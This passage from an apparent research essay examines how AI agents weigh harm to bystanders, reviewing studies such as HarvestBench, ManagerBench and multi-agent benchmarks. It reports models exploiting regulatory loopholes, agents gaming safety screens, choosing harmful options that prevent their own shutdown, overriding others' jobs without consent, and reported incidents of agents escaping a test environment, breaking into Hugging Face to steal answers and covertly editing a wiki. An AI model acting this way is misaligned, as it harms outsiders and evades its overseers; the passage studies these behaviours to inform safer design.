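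This avoids pricing a life, but someone still has to define "negligible". Without a cut-off, a one-in-a-billion chance of a death would outweigh the near certainty of paralysing ten people. The plant's agent also can't work out from the ranking how much of the company's money to spend on a slightly safer reactor.

Economists deal with that question by valuing small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. An agent could use such a figure, but the figure has two weaknesses here. It measures what people will pay for their own safety, and bystanders haven't agreed to sell theirs. Poorer people can also pay less, so an agent that used local figures would give less weight to risks in a poor neighbourhood. Using a single figure for everybody, and setting λ above 1 because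 the bystanders never consented, would deal with both weaknesses reasonably well.

Harm to privacy and reputation is probably the hardest for an agent to estimate. A leaked home address is a nuisance to most people but a mortal danger to someone hiding from a violent former partner, and the agent usually can't tell which it is. The software maintainer whom an agent attacked in public might have lost a career or suffered no harm. An average would badly understate the harm to the people with most to lose, so it seems better for the agent not to publish private facts or accusations about outsiders unless a person has approved it.

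### Can a model judge what is reasonable?

A negligence rule requires the agent to decide whether a precaution is reasonable, and people disagree about what is reasonable. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions to 500 people and to 26 models from 2024 and 2025. The questions asked for amounts, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Half the people gave the amount they thought reasonable, and the other half gave the amount they thought ideal. The models' answers mostly fell within the range of the human answers.

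But the models varied much less. Nearly all of them gave the landlord 24 hours, as if a flexible standard were a fixed rule. They also tended to favour governments and companies. Asked what share of its profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features, people gave a median answer of 15 percent and models 5 percent. People would let the government detain an immigrant for 10 days before deportation, while models would allow 90. Nobody knows the correct share for car safety, and Patel and colleagues didn't design their questions to detect bias. Still, a tendency to favour companies is a problem in an agent that has to decide how much of a company's money to spend on protecting strangers.

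Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, tested what makes models call someone negligent by repeating an experiment by the law professor Christopher Jaeger. Jaeger had people read about accidents and judge a person who had not taken a precaution. He varied how common the precaution was and whether it was worth its cost. On a 21-point scale, people's negligence ratings were about 5 points higher when 90 percent of others took the precaution than when 10 percent did. The ratings were only 1.1 points higher when the precaution was worth its cost than when it was not, a difference that could have been due to chance.

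Arbel gave the same cases to seven models, using fresh sessions so that they couldn't adjust their answers to match earlier ones. The models also gave more weight to common practice than to cost, but they exaggerated both effects. Common practice moved their scores by 9.7 points, and cost moved them by 4.4.

This is useful for predicting a jury, but less good for bystanders. If every firm runs overnight bursts, a model with these habits may conclude that the burst is reasonable, even when a cheap precaution would prevent the harm. The Hand formula ignores how common a precaution is, so an agent should work through the costs explicitly instead of relying on its first impression of what is reasonable.

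Both studies are relevant to Kauppinen's claim that machines couldn't tell recklessness from bad luck. He argued that telling them apart requires a kind of mind-reading that people do all the time. For example, a subway passenger resents someone who bumps into them through inattention, but not someone who lost their balance. Kauppinen thought it quite impossible for present and near-future vehicles to pick up such cues in real time.

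Arbel's results suggest that models can make at least a rough judgement about carelessness once somebody has written down the facts. A car has to work out the facts for itself in a fraction of a second, such as whether the men jumping over the wall are drunk students or lost marathon runners. So Kauppinen may still be right about cars, but his doubt applies much less to an agent on a server, which can read the messages and logs and usually has time to think.

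Neither study examined whether an activity was abnormally dangerous, and even the two judges in the tank car case disagreed about that. A developer could avoid some of the difficulty by listing activities that always need approval, such as changing the settings of a live reactor, so the agent has to judge only unlisted cases.

### Which country's law?

If a case involves a Texan firm, an Irish server and a Finnish clinic, the agent first has to find out where each of them is. Kolt and colleagues suggest that it could use location data, information about the user, and contracts that name a governing law, then consult a regularly updated database of each country's rules. They want tests of how accurately AI systems do this. They also note that it is unclear whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which law an agent follows.

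For harm to bystanders, the law of the place where they would be hurt seems the best starting point. The clinic never signed the firm's contract, so a clause choosing Texan law shouldn't reduce its protection. If the agent can't find out where the other customers are, it could follow the strictest law that might apply, as long as this isn't much of a burden. This won't work when one country requires the agent to keep a record that another requires it to delete, and the agent then needs a lawyer.

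The weighted-harm rule depends much less on jurisdiction. A lost morning does the clinic about the same harm wherever it is, and the agent has to check the law mainly for prohibitions.

### Gaming the rule

Once people know that an agent yields to avoid harming others, some will exploit this. Another customer on the server could label all its jobs as urgent so that the firm's agent always waits. The temptation to exaggerate grows with λ, so the agent should count losses it can check and treat other claims sceptically.

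The principal can cheat as well. If the rule protects only bystanders, a firm has a reason to describe them as participants, for example by telling its agent that the other customers have all agreed to some disruption. The agent should look for evidence of that agreement from the customers themselves, such as a reply to a notice, because the firm benefits if the agent believes the claim, even if it is false.

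A trained model may also find unintended gaps in the rule. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated settings with rules on subjects such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Of these, 32 used real regulations without the later amendments that had closed known loopholes. They trained a model to get good results under the rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Whenever it found one, they added a rule to close it.

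The trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes. Without this training, the same model found between 43 and 54 percent in the same number of attempts, depending on the search method. It already had much of the ability, perhaps because its earlier training data included accounts of the original scandals. When loopholes were closed, the search moved on to subtler ones. The model's safeguards rarely intervened, since a request to do well under a set of rules looks harmless.

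An agent trained on the weighted-harm rule could fail in the same way, by learning to lower the recorded harm instead of the real harm. It might divide a large job into pieces that each fall below the limit for a trivial risk, or prefer victims who are unlikely to complain. It might also describe a change to a reactor as routine maintenance to get the change past the screen for dangerous activities. Developers should therefore test what happens to bystanders rather than rely on the agent's own calculations.

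### Asking, pricing and forbidding

An agent that lacks a figure can ask its principal. The firm knows how much the move is worth and whether Monday is a real deadline. But the firm is a poor judge of what the clinic's morning is worth, and it benefits from a low estimate, so the agent should ask the clinic directly where it can.

How the agent describes a risk affects the answer it gets. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well language models put probabilities into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and two Qwen3 models scored 0.78 and 0.70, but the rest were generally miscalibrated. No model scored above 0.40 at conveying how uncertain an estimate was. A firm that reads "a small risk" may approve something it would have refused if the agent had written "probably 2 percent, but possibly 10".

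Insurance prices can supply risk estimates that neither the agent nor the principal could make. An insurer that covers many chemical plants may have seen a thousand such changes, more than any one plant will ever see. With a markup of 20 percent, full cover for the leak would cost £12,000 if the insurer put the risk at 1 in 1,000, and £120,000 if it put the risk at 1 in 100. The agent can compare the quote with the £30,000 saving without knowing any chemistry.

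But ordinary liability insurance covers only what the policyholder would legally owe, so its price would probably leave out the clinic's lost morning. Insurers also have no records for a new kind of agent, so the price is a weak guide to its risks. If many plants use copies of the same model, one flaw could make them all fail at once, and years of separate small accidents wouldn't reveal that danger. If an insurer refuses to quote, the agent can still infer that its own estimate is probably no better than a guess.

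A simple prohibition is usually safer when estimates are this poor and the loss would be permanent. An agent doesn't need to estimate a probability to obey a rule against disabling a reactor's automatic shut-down system. Such a rule will occasionally forbid the right action, and a trained model may search for ways around it. But it is far easier for a separate program to check whether the shut-down system is enabled than to check a calculation full of guesses.

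When money can repair the losses, the agent can test how much its choice depends on an uncertain estimate. When the separate machine cost $5,000, the burst was the better option overall because its expected harm was $4,000. That figure assumed a 2 percent chance of a crash, and the burst is better only if the chance is below 2.5 percent. Few agents could tell 2 percent from 3. If the agent rents the machine and the risk was 2 percent, it has spent $1,000 more than the expected harm it avoided. If it runs the burst and the risk was 20 percent, the others lose $40,000 on average to save the firm $5,000. The agent should therefore rent the machine unless it has good evidence for the lower figure.

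## Do present AI agents accept costs to spare others?

An agent may estimate the harm to strangers correctly and still choose the method that causes it. Researchers took an early step towards measuring this in 2023 with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores the harmful choices of AI agents in text adventure games. Some newer tests put a price on the harmless option, so they come close to measuring λ, the weight an agent gives to harm done to others. (The loyalty tests for bargaining agents can't do this, because they score only what the principal loses.)

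### Paying fuel to spare an animal

In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine language models drove tractors to harvest corn on a simulated farm. An autopilot steers and stops whenever something blocks the route. The model can then drive over the obstacle, swerve around it or leave the pasture, which uses much more fuel. A swerve usually uses 2 units of fuel, though about a fifth of swerves use none. Driving over an animal or a hay bale carries no penalty, while hitting a rock uses 10 units and dents the tractor.

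Each model worked 30 shifts under each of two briefings. One briefing tells the model that its score depends on crops, teamwork and its morality, and leaves it to decide what counts as moral. The other omits morality. Neither mentions animals. Over 7,201 decisions, the models drove over obstacles at these rates:

| Model | Animals, with the moral line | Animals, without it | Hay bales, with the moral line |
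|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% | 95% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | not comparable | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99% |

The models almost never hit rocks, so they understood the controls and the penalties. Their kill rates also did not track their ability. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn and killed only 3 animals in 712 encounters, while GPT-4o mini harvested nearly as much and killed almost every animal in its way.

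Six of the models reason in writing before they answer and completed both sets of shifts as planned. With the moral line, five of these six killed fewer than 6 percent of the animals they met, but without it all six killed more than 84 percent. Three of them killed every animal when the line was absent, even when swerving would have lost them nothing. An agent with a λ even slightly above zero would have swerved in those cases, so these three models gave the animals no weight until the briefing mentioned morality. Without the moral line, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that one pig was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". With the line, it called the pig a living creature and gave up the 2 units to spare it.

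The moral briefing had little effect without reasoning. When Brazilek and colleagues switched reasoning off, Haiku's kill rate under the moral briefing rose from 4.5 to 94.3 percent.

The experiment also varied the price of a swerve. Claude Sonnet 5 killed 17 percent of the animals at a price of 1 unit and 38.7 percent at 8 units, while Terra still spared about 95 percent at the highest price. An agent that gave every animal the same fixed weight would swerve up to some price and never above it. Sonnet 5's kill rate rose gradually, which suggests that the weight it gave varied from case to case, perhaps with the animal. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which may mean they were partly protecting the farmer's property. Another possible reason is that some of the wild animals, such as mice, are pests.

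### How well does a moral instruction hold up?

The briefing contained four bullet points left over from an earlier version of the game, about moves, fuel, harvesting and radio messages. None mentioned animals, although one said that the tractor flattened anything in its path for free. When Brazilek and colleagues later removed all four, Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from about 18 percent to about 3 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from about 39 percent to about 4 percent. Filler text of the same length did not cause a similar increase in Gemini's kill rate, and no single bullet explained the difference. Gemini's reasoning mentioned morality in 65 percent of its encounters with animals when the briefing included the bullets, and in 94 percent when it did not.

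This is a problem for a developer who hopes to protect bystanders with one general sentence in an agent's instructions, because a working agent's instructions are mostly about its job and usually much longer than four bullets. A specific instruction worked better. When the researchers told Sonnet 5 and Haiku that their treatment of animals would count towards the score, both killed fewer than 1 percent of the animals, even with the four bullets still in place. But a developer can name only the bystanders it has thought of, and may overlook a dental clinic on a shared server.

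The neighbour's field is a closer match to the clinic. The list of possible destinations clearly labelled the field as the neighbour's, but all nine models took corn from it, each taking on average between 1.9 and 4.3 of its five crops per shift. The moral line made no significant difference. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the line worked for animals because the game stopped and spelled out the choice each time. Nothing would stop the firm's agent before an overnight burst to offer it the separate machine, so the agent would have to notice that choice by itself.

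The experiment has other limits. A model that runs over an opossum may take far more care with a person. The scenario was also recognisably a game, although telling the models that it was an evaluation significantly changed only Sonnet 5's behaviour and not Haiku's. And the sacrifice was small in practice, because no tractor ever ran out of fuel. The high kill rates are therefore more informative than the low ones, since a model that won't give up fuel it doesn't need is unlikely to give up much for a stranger. Models that swerved at a loss of 2 units of fuel might still not spend $5,000 of their principal's money to spare someone.

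### When the harm falls on people

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested eight versions of language models in scenarios where the model manages something such as a farm. The model must choose between an option that meets its target but harms people, for instance by causing minor injuries to farm workers, and a safe option that misses the target. A second set of scenarios replaces the people with cheap, easily replaced objects such as furniture, to detect models that avoid any damage at all.

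Qwen-3-8B chose the safe option in only 7 percent of the scenarios with human victims, GPT-4o in 44 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 in 96 percent. But Sonnet 4 accepted damage to furniture in only 13 percent of the control scenarios. It would probably give up a valuable task to protect furniture, which is the weakness of a rule against any material risk. GPT-5 was less extreme, choosing the safe option in about 88 percent of the scenarios with human victims and accepting damage to furniture in 41 to 44 percent of the control scenarios.

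When Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful, the models' ratings were close to those of human volunteers, so misunderstanding the harm doesn't explain their failures. The models also responded to the stakes somewhat as a weighted rule would. All of them avoided harm more often when it affected 15 percent of people instead of 5 percent, and several accepted it more often when the benefit was larger.

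Adding the instruction "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters" cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of safe choices from 56 percent to less than 1 percent. The rates for GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. A principal in a hurry can easily write something like this without meaning to let the agent hurt people.

These models are more than a year old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. Many of the victims were workers or customers, who are not bystanders in the strict sense. Many of the harmful options also benefited the AI system itself, for example by preventing its shutdown, so the results reflect self-interest as well as loyalty to the principal.

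### One agent each, or one for everybody

Many agents can share a server, each working for a different customer. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Across 77 scenarios in four settings, the teams did worse for the group in every setting.

In the setting most like the server, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the separate agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value even though they could message each other, compared with 64 percent for the single agent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without agreement or warning 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5's never did.

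Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same scenario. On the economic view, an agent that stops a trivial job to make room for an important one has done the right thing. But the researcher whose job was stopped still has a complaint, despite the higher total, because nobody asked first or offered anything in return.

Separate agents can also be too considerate, sparing a stranger a small inconvenience while a patient who urgently needs care waits. In another setting, patients' agents call a fully booked clinic. An urgent patient can be seen in time only if somebody's routine appointment is moved, and the run counts as a success only if the displaced patient gets a new appointment. Opus 5's agents succeeded for 70.5 percent of urgent patients and the single agent for 84.3 percent. When Opus 5's agents failed, the urgent patient usually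 got a later day because the agents wouldn't displace a routine booking. Clear instructions to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before hanging up raised their success rate to 95.3 percent.

Agents sometimes cause harm that looks like indifference because they haven't read a message. In a third setting, people's assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and one person has a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in at least 94 percent of runs, but had seen it in time in only 47 to 67 percent, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues blocked agents from checking out until they had read their messages. This fixed 73 percent of the runs that Opus 5 had failed, while repeating those runs without the block fixed 45.5 percent. Unread messages don't explain every failure,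 though, because even agents that had seen the request ignored it in roughly a third or more of runs.

### Harm that no agent checks for

Agents working for the same principal can still neglect outsiders if each thinks safety is another agent's job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions ask for a program that catches at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

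No program can do both. The test has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and a budget of $100,000 pays for treating at most 14:

14 × $4,000 + 86 × $500 = $99,000.

So a program that stays within budget must miss at least half the cases. The agents have to decide how much of the hospital's money to spend on saving patients, which is close to choosing λ. (The patients' records were synthetic.)

A team of one manager and eight programmers usually made choices that were worse for the patients than those of a single agent running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's, which amounts to about 16 more deaths among the 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and between 1 and 5 points for two less capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading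 misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Developers therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing only one agent or only one task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the news task.

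The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements first and to put one agent in charge of safety, with permission to change any part of the program. Telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review each other's work. For the overnight burst, a firm with several agents could make one of them responsible for the other customers. The study covers only Claude models, so this remedy may not work as well with other models.

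Choudhury and colleagues found a related problem among agents that help each other. In their tests, two agents work on the same software, and one needs a change to a file that the other controls. The obvious change breaks a service belonging to an absent third team, but a safe alternative always exists. Of the completed changes, 43.7 percent harmed the absent team. The rate was at most 1.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and ranged from 25 to 75 percent for GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models.

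By default, the agents didn't know about the harm and lost no points for it. The penalty described earlier nearly halved the GPT model's rate, so these agents responded to penalties, unlike the scripted ones in SWARM. Showing the agents which earlier edits had broken something, without any penalty, worked about as well, cutting the rate from 44 to 21 percent. Unlike the penalty, it also made the agents help more often, on 87 percent of tasks instead of 77.5 percent. Much of the damage seems to have come from the agents not knowing about it, which is encouraging for cases where somebody can report the harm.

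### Asking agents about responsibility

Asking an agent how responsible it feels would be a simpler way to predict its behaviour. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested whether such answers match what agents do. They had 800 agents, all based on Llama-3.3-70B, play a game that 764 people had already played. Players choose one of nine places to look for food, and the places with more food are more likely to have a predator. After practising alone, they play in pairs. Each pair goes to the midpoint of its two choices and shares the result, and each player then divides the credit or blame between the two of them.

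Okada and colleagues used these choices to estimate how much weight each player gave to the partner's results. The average weight was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents, and 42 percent of the agents gave their partner zero or negative weight. People who gave their partner more weight also took credit and blame more evenly. This link was weaker among agents and disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the two partners' choices were, so an agent that readily accepted its share of the blame was no more likely to compromise.

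The study tested only one older model, and the partner in it shared the winnings, so wasn't a bystander. Still, it gives a reason to distrust an agent's assurance that it will look after third parties. The models in ManagerBench also rated harm much as people do, but often chose the harmful option anyway.

### Harm to outsiders outside the laboratory

Some agents have already harmed outsiders while working on a task, including the one that attacked a software maintainer and the one that erased PocketOS's data. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, they broke in to steal the answers to the test they were taking. The break-in resembles the choice in HarvestBench, but on a much larger scale, because the models got closer to their goal by harming a company that had no part in the task.

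OpenAI's agents had also used a volunteer-run German programming wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that they made more than 15,000 edits and that nobody noticed until late August. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, adds that OpenAI failed to disclose the incident. The volunteers could hardly have asked for compensation while they didn't know whose agents were editing their site.

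Incidents like these prove that agents can harm outsiders in pursuit of a task, but they don't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the tasks that went well. Styles and Miller (2026), in *WorkBench Revisited*, measured the rate of one kind of harm by giving agents simulated office tasks and counting unintended harmful actions, such as emailing the wrong person. GPT-4 took such actions on 26 percent of tasks in 2024, and Claude Fable 5 on 1.9 percent in 2026, while the share of tasks completed rose from 43 to 98 percent. An office that gave Fable 5 a thousand such tasks a day could still expect about 19 harmful mistakes.

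Better models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the overnight burst would be deliberate. Killing an animal in HarvestBench was also a choice, and the more capable models didn't consistently spare more animals. Nearly all of them stopped sparing animals when the briefing no longer mentioned morality.
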